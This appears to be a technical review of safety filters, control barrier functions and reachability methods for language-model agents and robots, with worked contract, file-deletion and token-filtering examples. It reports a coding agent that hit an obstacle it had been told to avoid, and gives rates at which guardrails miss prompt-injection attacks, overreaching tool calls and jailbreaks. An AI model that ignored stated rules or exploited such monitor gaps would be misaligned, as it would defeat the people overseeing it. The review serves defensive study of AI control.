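# Control barrier functions and safety-critical reinforcement learning for language-model agents: what has been shown and what remains open

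## Safety filters, barrier functions and language-model agents

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or changes those that would lead to failure. Control engineers build such filters for cars, drones and walking robots. One of their main mathematical tools is the control barrier function (CBF), a function of the system's state that is non-negative on a chosen set of states. Some available action always stops the function from falling too fast, so the system can remain in the set. Another tool is safety-critical reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to estimate how close a situation will come to failure and which action avoids it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) was an early proposal to apply these methods to generative AI, and researchers have since built filters of this kind for language models.

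Many of them are meant for language-model agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps and see the results. At each step the agent reads a text about its situation, such as a web page or the output of the last command, and writes an action, such as a tool call, a shell command or a sentence of advice to a driver. Software or a person carries out the action, the world changes, and the agent receives a new text. The action the agent proposes, before any filtering, is called the nominal action.

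### Guardrails that flag and refuse

The usual safeguard at this point in the loop is a guardrail, typically a classifier that labels an input or output as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, a language model trained by Meta, does this for chat messages. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists many other guardrails, including toolkits that run a fixed sequence of checks around each model call, detectors for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and guards that turn a written request into code and run that code against the agent's actions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that many of these guardrails, despite their different mechanisms, have a binary output that either allows an action or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier gate now runs by default in the company's coding agent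 on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, where it screens tool calls for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

How much a guardrail catches depends on what its makers trained it to recognise. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads, it flagged only 54% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless cases. A taxonomy of harmful content is of limited use for deciding whether the user wanted a bank transfer. Even a correct flag can block legitimate work, because the danger often enters an innocent task from outside, for instance through a poisoned web page. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that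 marking the whole task unsafe discards the innocent part along with the threat.

A more basic problem with refusal is that it can itself cause harm. When a chatbot declines to answer, usually nothing happens. But if an agent steering a car toward an obstacle at speed refuses to produce the next steering command, the refusal can cause the crash, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They also encountered this problem in a simulated driving task, for which they trained a classifier of the Llama Guard type. Its only fallback, like that of other such guardrails, was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate of the guardrails compared, but only because the simulation ended when it raised a flag, whereas a real car would keep moving. It got the car to its goal no more often than the language model did without a guardrail.

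### States, failures and the safe set

To do better than refusing, a filter needs a way to predict what happens next. In control theory, the state is the set of variables sufficient to predict how a system will behave. An action u changes the state x according to a rule called the dynamics, written x(next) = f(x, u). Pandya and colleagues apply these terms to a language-model agent. The state is the true condition of the world, such as where the car is or how much money is in the account. The action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A further mapping turns the string into an effect, such as turning the wheel when the text says "steer left". If the agent only gives advice, that mapping includes how a person responds to it. The agent observes the state only through text.

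The designer then names a failure set, which contains the states the system must never enter, and a margin function. The margin function gives each state a number for its distance from the failure set, and the number is negative inside the set. Both concern outcomes in the world, not the wording of the agent's output. For example, an agent holds $100 of a client's money and must keep at least $20. The failure set is every balance below $20, and the margin is the balance minus 20, so it starts at 80. Someone then offers the agent a contract that requires it to make three payments of $30, the first due on signing, with no right to cancel. If the agent signs and no other money comes in, the balance goes 100, 70, 40, 10 and the margin goes 80, 50, 20, −10.

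The failure occurs at the third payment, but the agent's last chance to prevent it was at the signature. After the first payment, the account still holds $70, but with two payments outstanding, failure is already unavoidable. The same balance would be safe if the agent had no debts, so a filter can distinguish the two situations only if the state includes the payments still owed.

This is why control engineers distinguish the failure set so carefully from the safe set. The safe set contains the states from which some course of action avoids failure for good, and it is generally smaller than the set of states that have not yet failed. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, give the case of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In the money example, a state is in the safe set if the balance is at least $20 plus $30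 for every payment outstanding, so $70 with two payments to come falls $10 short. (The vocabulary varies. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) uses "safe set" for the larger set, remarks that keeping a system in the whole of it is generally impossible, and picks out a smaller subset to work with.)

Forward invariance makes it possible to establish safety at all future times by checking one step at a time. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. If the set contains no failures, and every step from inside it ends inside it, the system never fails. Such a set is usually easy to find. Hsu and colleagues mention a robot that stays safe by never moving, and an agent that never spends a dollar is safe in the same way. Finding a large set is harder, and size matters because the filter keeps the agent out of everything outside the set, however useful. The largest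 such set, called the maximal safe set, leaves the agent the most freedom.

### What a filter consists of and how it intervenes

Hsu and colleagues show that very different safety filters have the same three parts. The monitor checks whether a proposed action is safe. The fallback policy provides a safe action if the proposed one is unsafe. The intervention scheme determines what action the system takes after the monitor flags a proposed action as unsafe.

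The monitor should pass an action only if the fallback policy could still keep the system safe afterwards, so that at least one safe action is available at the next step, whatever the agent proposes. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting guarantee: a system that starts inside the set that the fallback policy keeps invariant stays safe, provided the filter has the dynamics right and rejects every action that fails the monitor. For the agent with $100, the fallback is to decline the contract, which works only before the contract is signed. Pandya and colleagues observe that guardrails for language models typically have a monitor but no fallback policy.

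When a monitor flags an action, the crudest response is to halt the agent and perhaps hand the decision to a person. Halting is safe if the situation stays the same while the agent waits, as it does for an agent editing files but not for one driving a car. *SAFETY SENTRY* proposes three verdicts (execute, ask and refuse), which separate consulting the user from refusing the request.

A filter can also block an action and ask the agent for another. In the guardrail of *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a rejected action comes back with a short explanation and the agent proposes something else. If nothing passes within a fixed budget, the episode ends as a failure. Claude Code's gate works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, each denial returns to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer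 path, and after three denials in a row, or twenty in all, the software stops the agent and calls in the user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a retry rather than ending the session. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the gate's classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Sun and colleagues train a guardrail with an extra verdict, "update", which comes with written advice on how to keep the harmless part of the plan. None of these schemes guarantees that the agent's next proposal will be safe, or that it will come in time.

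A filter with a fallback policy can replace the agent's action. It lets the nominal action through if the next state lies in the safe set, and otherwise executes the fallback's action. With the maximal safe set, this is the least restrictive filter possible, because it overrides only actions that would make recovery impossible. But if the agent repeatedly tries to cross the boundary of the safe set, control switches back and forth between the agent and the fallback, which makes a vehicle move erratically.

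Engineers often prefer a safety filter that changes the agent's proposed action only as much as a safety condition requires. The correction is smooth only if the condition starts to restrict actions before the system reaches the boundary of the safe set.

### Control barrier functions

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0, for a smooth function h whose gradient does not vanish on the set's edge, is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing anywhere on that edge. It is awkward to build a controller from this condition because it applies only once the system is at the edge. Some earlier definitions of a control barrier function in effect required that h never decrease, which is safe but far too strict. If h were the account's margin, for example, the agent could never spend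 a dollar. The modern definition lets h decrease, but limits how fast it can do so more tightly as it approaches zero.

In symbols, h is a control barrier function if at every state in the set some available action u achieves

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = a·h for a positive constant a. Suppose for a moment that the agent with $100 spends continuously, at u dollars a day, and that h is its balance minus 20. Then ḣ = −u, and with a = 0.5 the condition becomes u ≤ 0.5 × (balance − 20). At a balance of $100 the agent may spend at most $40 a day, at $60 at most $20, and at $20 nothing. The balance sinks toward $20 and never passes it. If some error does push the account down to $10, the same condition (with α extended to negative numbers) requires the agent to take in at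 least $5 a day. Ames and colleagues stress this property for practical use, since noise and modelling errors do push real systems out of their safe sets, and the condition drives them back.

The filter that changes the action as little as possible now solves a small optimisation problem at every instant:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u_nom is the nominal action. In many vehicles and robots the action enters the dynamics linearly, ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The constraint is then linear in u too,

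∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)),

and, with simple limits on the actions, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve fast enough for real-time control. If the agent with $100 wants to spend $30 a day, the program returns 30. If it wants to spend $60, the program returns 40. With no limits on u there is even a formula: start from the nominal action and move it in the direction in which the constraint responds fastest, just far enough to remove the violation. (For language this step takes some extra thought, since there is no obvious squared distance between two sentences or two tool calls.)

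Agents act in steps, and for them the discrete version matters more:

h(next) ≥ r·h(now), with 0 ≤ r < 1.

The retention factor r is the share of the present margin that must remain after the step. Control papers often write it as 1 − γ, as in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020). After k steps, h is at least r^k times its starting value, so it cannot turn negative. If α(h) = a·h and each step lasts a time Δt, the continuous-time and discrete-time conditions agree when r = e^(−aΔt). At r = 0, the condition requires only that the next state not be a failure. Wang and colleagues warn that in discrete time the least-change problem is in general no longer convex, so a solver can get stuck on a suboptimal answer.

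With r = 0.5 and the margin as h, the filter allows the agent to sign the contract. The margin is 80 before signing, so it must be at least 40 afterwards, and signing lowers it to 50. At the next step the margin must be at least 25, but the second payment lowers it to 20. This violates the condition, and the agent has no other action available because the contract requires the payment.

This example does not contradict the theorem, because the margin function is not a barrier function. The definition requires every state in the set to have an action that meets the condition, and the state with $70 and two payments outstanding has none. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) uses the term "candidate" for a function like this one, which has the correct sign at each state. That property is necessary but not sufficient for a barrier function.

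Changing r does not fix this. With r = 0.4, the second payment also passes, because 20 meets the floor of 20, and the alarm comes even later, by one step. With r = 0.7, the filter rejects the signature because the floor is now 56, but it would reject a single harmless purchase of $30 for the same reason. It would also approve a contract for nine payments of $10, which leaves the account with the same $10 at the end.

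This problem is less obvious in vehicles. The natural margin for a car on a track is its distance from the edge, but the controls set accelerations, and the distance responds only after the speed and heading have changed. Engineers handle this with high-order barrier functions, which also account for how fast the distance is shrinking. When Wang and colleagues built one for a simulated car on a race track, the set it marked as safe contained many states outside the true maximal safe set, because the construction ignores the limits on how hard the car can accelerate, brake and turn.

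### The safety value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the other main approach, puts the whole future into the function from the start. (The name is that of the partial differential equation behind the continuous-time version.) Its central object is the safety value function, the smallest future margin that results when the agent does its best to avoid failure:

V(x) = max over courses of action of { min over present and future times of l },

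where l is the margin function. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set. Where V is negative, nothing the agent could do would prevent a failure.

Computing V does not require listing every possible future, because it satisfies a recursion, a relative of the Bellman equation in reinforcement learning:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

The worst margin from here on is the worse of the present margin and the worst margin that follows the best next action. For the contract, the calculation starts at the last payment and works backwards.

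| Situation | Balance | Payments outstanding | Margin | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | $100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Signed, first payment made | $70 | 2 | 50 | −10 |
| Second payment made | $40 | 1 | 20 | −10 |
| Third payment made | $10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

After the third payment, the margin and the value are both −10. One step earlier the margin is 20, but the value is still −10 because it is the minimum of the current margin and the value of the only possible next state. The value at $70 is −10 for the same reason. At $100 the agent still has a choice. Signing leads to a state with value −10 and declining keeps the value at 80, so the maximum is 80 and the state is safe, even though signing is unsafe. Checking only the margin one step ahead would approve the signature, because that margin is 50, but checking the value one step ahead would reject it.

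The difference shows up in the driving experiment by Pandya and colleagues. They trained their Llama Guard-style classifier to predict whether the *next* state would be a failure, so it checks only one step ahead. They also tried it with recovery policies in place of a simple stop, including one that drove nearly as well as their best reference controller when it controlled the car throughout. The success rate did not substantially improve, because the classifier could not reliably detect danger early enough for any recovery to be possible.

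The recursion connects the two approaches because it makes the value function itself a barrier function. It implies that V(now) is never larger than the best available V(next), so from any state in the safe set some action keeps V from decreasing, which satisfies the discrete barrier condition for every r. In continuous time, Hsu and colleagues also require V to be continuously differentiable, which it often is not. With V instead of the margin as h, the barrier filter rejects the contract at the signature, because V would be −10, below the floor of 40.

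The barrier filter also rejects some harmless actions. Suppose the contract took two payments instead of three. The balance would end at $40, and the value after signing would be 20. A filter that replaces actions only at the boundary would approve the contract, since 20 is not negative. The barrier filter with r = 0.5 still requires a value of at least 40, so it would reject the contract even though signing would do no harm. The barrier filter intervenes gradually by using r to limit how fast the agent may use up its reserve, and this limit applies even when faster use would be safe.

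The choice between the approaches depends largely on computation. A given margin function has only one value function V, and the classical method computes it on a grid covering every combination of the state variables. The race car in the tutorial by Wang and colleagues has five variables and a grid of about 159 million points, and the method is generally impractical beyond six variables. A barrier function is any function that meets the inequality, so a designer can accept a smaller safe set in exchange for a function that is easier to compute, though there is no general method for finding one. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines the two in a single function that recovers the maximal safe set and still allows a least-change filter. Grids don't work when the state is a conversation or a web page, so researchers estimate the value function by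 reinforcement learning or predict consequences with a learned world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Any guarantee then depends on how accurate the learned function or model is.

### Where a filter can act

Where the filter sits in the agent's loop determines what counts as the state and the action. A filter can act on the text as the model writes it, or on the hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes on the way to each word. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains classifiers on these vectors, treats the classifiers as barrier functions, and shifts the vectors by solving a quadratic program of the kind above. A filter on conversation turns takes a whole reply as the action, as in the example from *Human-AI Safety* in which the filter amends an assistant's reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl.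 Claude Code's classifier acts on tool calls before they affect files and servers. Filters on physical commands belong to ordinary control engineering. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the language model adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes, a much faster controller keeps the machine stable, and the model's outputs pass through a safety filter before they take effect. A filter at this level also needs fresh estimates of the state, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails (*Physical AI*, 2026).

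## Specifying the harm, the state and the point of intervention

Before any algorithm can compute a safe set, the builder of a filter at any level has to decide what counts as harm, what information the filter has about the situation, what counts as one action, and what happens if the filter stops the agent. Later proofs cannot correct a mistake in these decisions, because every guarantee takes the specification as given.

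### Harm as an outcome or as a label

One option is to define harm by what happens in the world. In Pandya and colleagues' shopping task, the margin is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. In their driving task, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Observing these outcomes requires a simulator or a log of real use. Pandya and colleagues trained in simulators, but note that many kinds of agent still lack a reliable one. Most agents already keep logs, but a log contains little information about disasters that have not happened.

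The measurement can also fail to capture what matters. For example, a guard could keep to the budget by emptying the cart. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to do a household task without disturbing an obstacle. Its software counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extended the benchmark to moving obstacles and also recorded whether the arm had touched them. The paper's filter cut collisions from 66% of episodes to 27% by the 1 mm rule, and from 54% to 13% when only actual contact counted.

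The other option is to label text. Annotators or a language model read a request or a proposed action and mark it safe or unsafe. This needs no simulator, and it works for harms that have no natural numerical measure, such as a breach of privacy. But a label records how an action looks to the labeller, who may not know its consequences. Pandya and colleagues trained two driving policies on labels for single actions. When a language model judged whether each action would keep the car safe, the car reached its goal in 44% of runs. When the labels came from a reference controller that knew the car's true position, the car reached its goal in 82% of runs, slightly more than the 77% for their own policy, which was trained on outcomes. So labels can work if the labeller knows the consequences, but a builder with such a labeller probably has a simulator already.

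*ShieldVLA* (2026) combines the two options. It trains a robot's policy with an estimate of the safety value function, but a vision-language model supplies the training signal by scoring what the cameras show against a rubric. It reduced the accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA, an earlier safety training method for such policies. The value function would not reflect a harm that the rubric leaves out, however well the training went.

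### What the filter knows

The obvious state for a language-model agent is its transcript, which contains everything the agent has seen, including every prompt, call and reply so far. But transcripts grow without limit and hardly ever repeat, and a filter can learn from past cases only if they recur.

A neural network can turn the text into vectors of numbers instead. In the driving task, each description of the scene becomes 370 vectors of 1,024 numbers, from which the filter learns to recognise danger. The builder does not have to decide in advance what matters, but nobody can easily check what the filter has learned. For example, a person reading the numbers could not tell if the filter ignored the payments still owed under a contract.

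Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, replace the transcript with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent holds write access or whether it is inside a protected directory. With k facts there are at most 2^k states, an engineer can read them, and the same state turns up in the logs again and again. The price is a strong assumption, the Markov property: once the filter knows the facts and the next action, the rest of the transcript must hold no further information about what happens next. In the contract example, the account balance alone fails this condition. (Logs allow a statistical test of the assumption.)

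### How finely to divide actions

The damage done by a "delete" command depends on the path. Baheri and Wei therefore let the designer split a tool's actions into types based on the arguments that matter, so "delete" and "delete in the production directory" can fall under different rules. Any relevant detail that the action type leaves out must be included in the facts.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, go further and judge each argument of a call separately. A web page the agent has read may legitimately influence the body of an email but should never determine the recipient. If a checker gets the recipient wrong in 5% of calls and never errs on the nine other fields, its average error per field is 0.5%, which looks harmless. Their method therefore gives each kind of argument its own threshold and risk budget. In tests with six language models on AgentDojo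 and a similar benchmark, InjecAgent, it kept to those budgets more consistently than the comparison methods.

Finer tool types require more data. With 20 tool types and 32 states, the filter needs data on the results of 640 combinations, and splitting every tool by three kinds of path raises that to 1,920. For a general-purpose tool, however, a single type can be too broad. A shell command can do almost anything the other tools can, so a type called "run a shell command" is nearly useless for deciding what to permit.

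### What cannot be undone, and whether stopping is safe

Baheri and Wei give deleting a database and wiring a payment as examples of actions that cannot be undone. In their model, a system that enters an unsafe state never leaves it, so the goal is to limit the probability of entering one before the task ends. Whether an action can be undone often depends on circumstances. For example, a deleted file is lost only if there is no backup.

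They also assume that the agent can always stop safely by taking a HALT action, which hands control to a person and ends the episode. Even in work on files, stopping safely takes some care. An agent replacing a folder can stop halfway without loss if it copies in the new version before deleting the old one, but if it deletes first, stopping halfway leaves nothing in place. For a moving car, the specification has to name a fallback policy that keeps steering.

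### A specification for a file-handling agent

Suppose an agent has to free up disk space on a server. It may clear a scratch directory, but it must protect the customer records next to it. The harm is the outcome in which a record is gone or overwritten and no copy exists. Three facts describe the situation: whether the agent has write access, whether the backup of the records is up to date, and whether a record is lost for good. The first two facts give four working states. They no longer matter once a record is lost for good, so the loss is a single state. A sixth state represents the agent having stopped.

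| Tool type | What it changes | When the filter permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing | Always |
| Request write access | The agent gains write access | Always |
| Delete or overwrite in the scratch directory | None of the three facts | Always |
| Back up the records | Adds a dated copy, so the backup is up to date | Always |
| Delete or overwrite a record | With an up-to-date backup, the backup becomes out of date; without one, the record is lost | Only with an up-to-date backup |
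| HALT | The task ends and a person takes over | Always |

If the agent tries to delete a record while the backup is out of date, the filter blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent can then make a backup and try again. Deleting ten records this way takes ten backups. With a more specific check, for example whether the backup contains the current version of the record being deleted, one backup would be enough, but the filter would have to run the check for every record.

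The state should include whether the agent has write access, even though no rule in the table depends on it, because a deletion without write access fails and changes nothing. If the builder left this fact out and half of the logged deletion attempts came from agents without access, deleting a record without a backup would appear to cause a loss only half the time.

Other gaps are harder to spot. A link in the scratch directory can point to a customer record, so the filter has to resolve the path before it assigns a type to the call. Another program may change the records after the backup, and the filter then treats an outdated backup as current.

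This specification has no measure of distance to failure, because a record is either lost or not. A barrier condition needs one, because it slows the system's approach to a boundary. The natural filter here is therefore a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state, like the last column of the table.

### Correcting the commands of robots

For a robot arm, the distance to failure is a physical distance, and engineers largely know the equations of motion. A conventional CBF can therefore correct the final command before it reaches the motors. Researchers have tried this on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands.

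Hu and colleagues built a filter of this kind, called AEGIS. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object, depth cameras measure it, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid around it. A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program changes the command as little as possible subject to ḣ ≥ −10h. The gap may therefore close at up to 50 cm per second when it is 5 cm wide, and at up to 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm wide.

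In 1,600 simulated episodes on SafeLIBERO, the arm avoided the obstacle 68.9% of the time with AEGIS and 17.1% without it. It also completed more tasks with AEGIS (67.5%) than without it (57.8%), partly because knocking things over can hide the object the arm needs.

The accompanying theorem rules out every collision between gripper and obstacle, provided that perception is accurate and the ellipsoids enclose both. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to errors in perception and to the parts of the arm that the ellipsoid does not cover. Experiments by Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest that there are other causes too. They put five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, which lowered collisions with stationary obstacles from 31.3% to 25.2%. In a test with a moving obstacle, the arm disturbed it in 46.0% of episodes without a filter and in 22.4% with one. When they gave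 the filter the obstacle's exact shape and motion, the arm still disturbed it in 18.4% of episodes.

They list several ways their system departs from the theory. The filter runs at intervals, predicts the arm's movement only approximately, and does not account for how the obstacle moves between updates. If the quadratic program has no solution, the software executes the original command unfiltered. On a real arm, the filter reduced episodes with contact from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16, while completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

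A filter on the final command also acts late. It can alter a motion but cannot plan a different route, and its corrections may push the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data. On the longest SafeLIBERO tasks, AEGIS lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies barrier constraints earlier, while the model is still generating the motion.

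*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) checks a robot's plan before its arm moves. The robot is controlled by a coding agent, a language model that moves the arm by writing programs. The prompt forbids the agent to touch an obstacle, but with GPT-6 Astra as the model, the agent restated the rule in its reasoning and still hit the obstacle in about two thirds of episodes. SafeHarness adds a checker outside the language model that rejects any route passing within 12 cm of the obstacle and prompts the agent for a new one. A second component chooses the side from which to grasp. With both, obstacle avoidance rose from 34.4% to 91.9% and task success from 50.0% to 81.2%.

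| Filter on SafeLIBERO | Where it acts | Obstacle avoided | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| AEGIS | Final command, gripper only | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Five ellipsoids | Final command, gripper to forearm | 73.0% | 60.3% |
| Constrained flow matching | Generation of the motion | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| SafeHarness | Planned route and grasp | 91.9% | 81.2% |

These rows come from separate experiments. SafeHarness also uses a coding agent to control the robot, and its figures come from 320 episodes, so its lead over AEGIS does not isolate the benefit of checking early. The rise from 34.4% to 91.9% is better evidence of that benefit, because the agent and its other tools stayed the same.

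In vehicles, the language model can stay out of the fast control loop altogether. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, use it to turn a driver's wishes into a safe set. A controller with a model of the vehicle and a running estimate of the road's friction then computes the probability Ψ that the car will stay in the set over a fixed horizon. With the simplest choice of its parameters, the constraint on each command is the discrete barrier condition applied to this probability:

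E[Ψ(next)] − (1 − ε) ≥ r·(Ψ(now) − (1 − ε)),

where ε is the risk the driver accepts. If the driver demands 95% and the car is now at 99%, then with r = 0.5 the expected probability after the next step must be at least 97%. The demonstration was a simulation of lane keeping on slippery roads.

The controller enforces whatever set the language model has written, even if that set is wrong. Du and Chan propose treating the errors of a language model in this supervisory role as a bounded disturbance, which a robust controller can tolerate. That seems right when the model sets a speed limit slightly too high, but much less so when it gets wrong which part of the road is closed.

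### Harmful instructions that involve no collision

A collision guarantee concerns the distance between a robot and an object, but a robot can follow many harmful instructions without hitting anything. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested several such instructions, including blocking an emergency exit and hiding to watch someone. A robot can do either while the barrier function h stays positive.

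The RoboGuard filter starts from general rules about privacy, physical harm and hazardous areas. A separate language model, which does not receive the user's messages, applies these rules to the robot's current map and writes specific restrictions in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what may happen and in what order. A program checks each plan against the restrictions and replaces any plan that violates them. Under the strongest jailbreak prepared without access to the filter, the planner complied with 92.3% of the harmful requests when unprotected and 2.3% with RoboGuard. RoboGuard still let all the harmless tasks through. Attackers who could see the filter's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time.

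RoboGuard also has a theorem, which guarantees that the final plan always satisfies the restrictions. But a language model writes those restrictions, and the failures arose when they did not capture the harm, for instance in cases where the model had to recognise that a hammer can serve as a weapon. The formal method enforces the restrictions without correcting them. Ravichandran and colleagues add that temporal logic may be unsuitable where safety depends on the robot's dynamics, which CBFs handle well.

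### The proposal for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can be enough. They illustrate this with a care robot that must visit three rooms, offer water if needed and leave resting residents alone. A user layer compares the plan with the instruction, the rules and ethical constraints, and rejects a plan that omits the water. An operational layer then examines the surroundings, blocks one room because of a clinical procedure and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor. While the robot moves, a functional layer stops it when a resident steps out, and a CBF limits the force of its arm.

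Their argument depends on when information becomes available. The instruction is available before the robot has observed anything, but the condition of the corridor is known only once the sensors have measured it, and the exact motion is known only while the robot moves. A check made at one of these moments lacks the information that arrives later. Each layer therefore gets an assume-guarantee contract. If its assumption holds, the layer guarantees some property with a certain probability, and that property is the next layer's assumption. If each guarantee holds with probability 0.99, all three hold together with probability at least 0.97. This calculation counts a failure in any layer as a failure of the whole, so it does not treat the layers as backups for one another.

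Bensalem and colleagues also give a sharper lower bound, which adds back the probabilities that two layers fail together, but it is wrong as printed. Suppose all three layers fail together 1% of the time and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 100% because it ignores triple failures. Such joint failures could happen if the same language model sits behind several layers, a problem that Bensalem and colleagues raise themselves. Estimating the probabilities is also an open problem, because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones and standard statistical bounds assume independence.

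One can also object that three layers aren't necessary, because a single component could run at all three moments and use whatever information has arrived. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a component would implicitly contain the three stages. The reply is fair, but it makes much of the claim a matter of definition.

The order of the checks does not always fit either. In one of the RoboGuard tests, the robot received an instruction to find a person and run into them. Its map showed nobody at first, so the filter let it explore, and the relevant restriction appeared only once a person was on the map. Whether an instruction is harmful can thus depend on what the robot finds. The three-layer design allows for this by sending failed plans back to the user layer, but then the check of intent comes after some observation. An agent that only edits files also has no motion to control, so the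 functional layer would be of very little use.

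## Filtering words and conversation turns

Barrier filters can act on text as well as motion. Researchers have built one kind that checks each token as the model writes it and another that checks each turn of a conversation. Both measure harm by the label a neural network gives the text rather than by outcomes in the world.

### Removing tokens that lower the score too fast

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applied the barrier condition to a language model's choice of words, and *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) extended the method. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and samples the next token from those probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue treat the text as the state and the next token as the action. The dynamics are then known exactly, because the next state is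 the old text with one more token at the end. The uncertain part is the barrier function h, which has to give every text a score.

Their experiments aimed at cheerful text, not safe text. A sentiment classifier gives each text a negative, a neutral and a positive score, which add up to 1, and h is the positive score minus the larger of the other two. Before the model picks a token, the filter appends each candidate to the text, scores the result, and checks the discrete barrier condition:

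h(text + token) ≥ r·h(text).

A token that fails gets probability zero. The filter then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the text so far scores 0.6 and r = 0.4, so the next text must score at least 0.24.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score of the resulting text | Probability after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
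| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The filter removes A because the score would fall too far in one step, even though the text would still count as positive. If the model then picks B, the floor for the next token drops to 0.12.

### Why this is the smallest change

Since there is no squared distance between tokens to minimise, Miyaoka and Inoue measure how far the filter changes the list of probabilities. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

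D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t)·ln(Q(t)/P(t)),

where P holds the model's probabilities and Q the filtered ones. It is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they move apart.

Let P(A) be the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens, and let P* be the model's list after removing the others and rescaling. For any Q that uses only permitted tokens, the divergence splits into two parts:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q‖P*) − ln P(A).

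The last term does not depend on Q, and D(Q‖P*) is zero only if Q equals P*. So rescaling is the smallest possible change. In the example, its divergence from the original distribution is −ln 0.5, about 0.693, whereas giving B and C equal chances would produce a divergence of 0.714.

This holds for each token but not for the whole text. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with either of two permitted words, A and B, and that 90% of the continuations after A pass the filter but only 10% after B. With token-by-token filtering, the model still begins with each word half the time, and the filter must discard 90% of the continuations after B. The smallest change to the distribution over whole texts would make the model begin with A 90% of the time. Its divergence from the unfiltered model is 0.69, compared with 1.20 for the token-by-token filter.

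Because h scores only the present text and not where it can lead, the filter can reach a point where no next token is permitted, as the agent with the contract did. Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that a permitted token always exists. Their software checks the model's tokens from most to least probable until it finds 30 that pass. In text, some token is usually permitted, but it may be one that no person would write there.

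### The experiment with cheerful text

The revised paper reports a test of the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The model continued 50 openings of five tokens each, adding up to 30 new tokens to each one. GPT-5-mini then rated how natural and how positive the resulting texts were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Naturalness | Positiveness | Tokens blocked per text | Seconds per token |
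|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0 | 0.114 |
| r = 0 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 368 | 0.141 |
| r = 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 299 | 0.135 |
| r = 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 469 | 0.137 |
| r = 0.6 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 335 | 0.135 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 575 | 0.140 |
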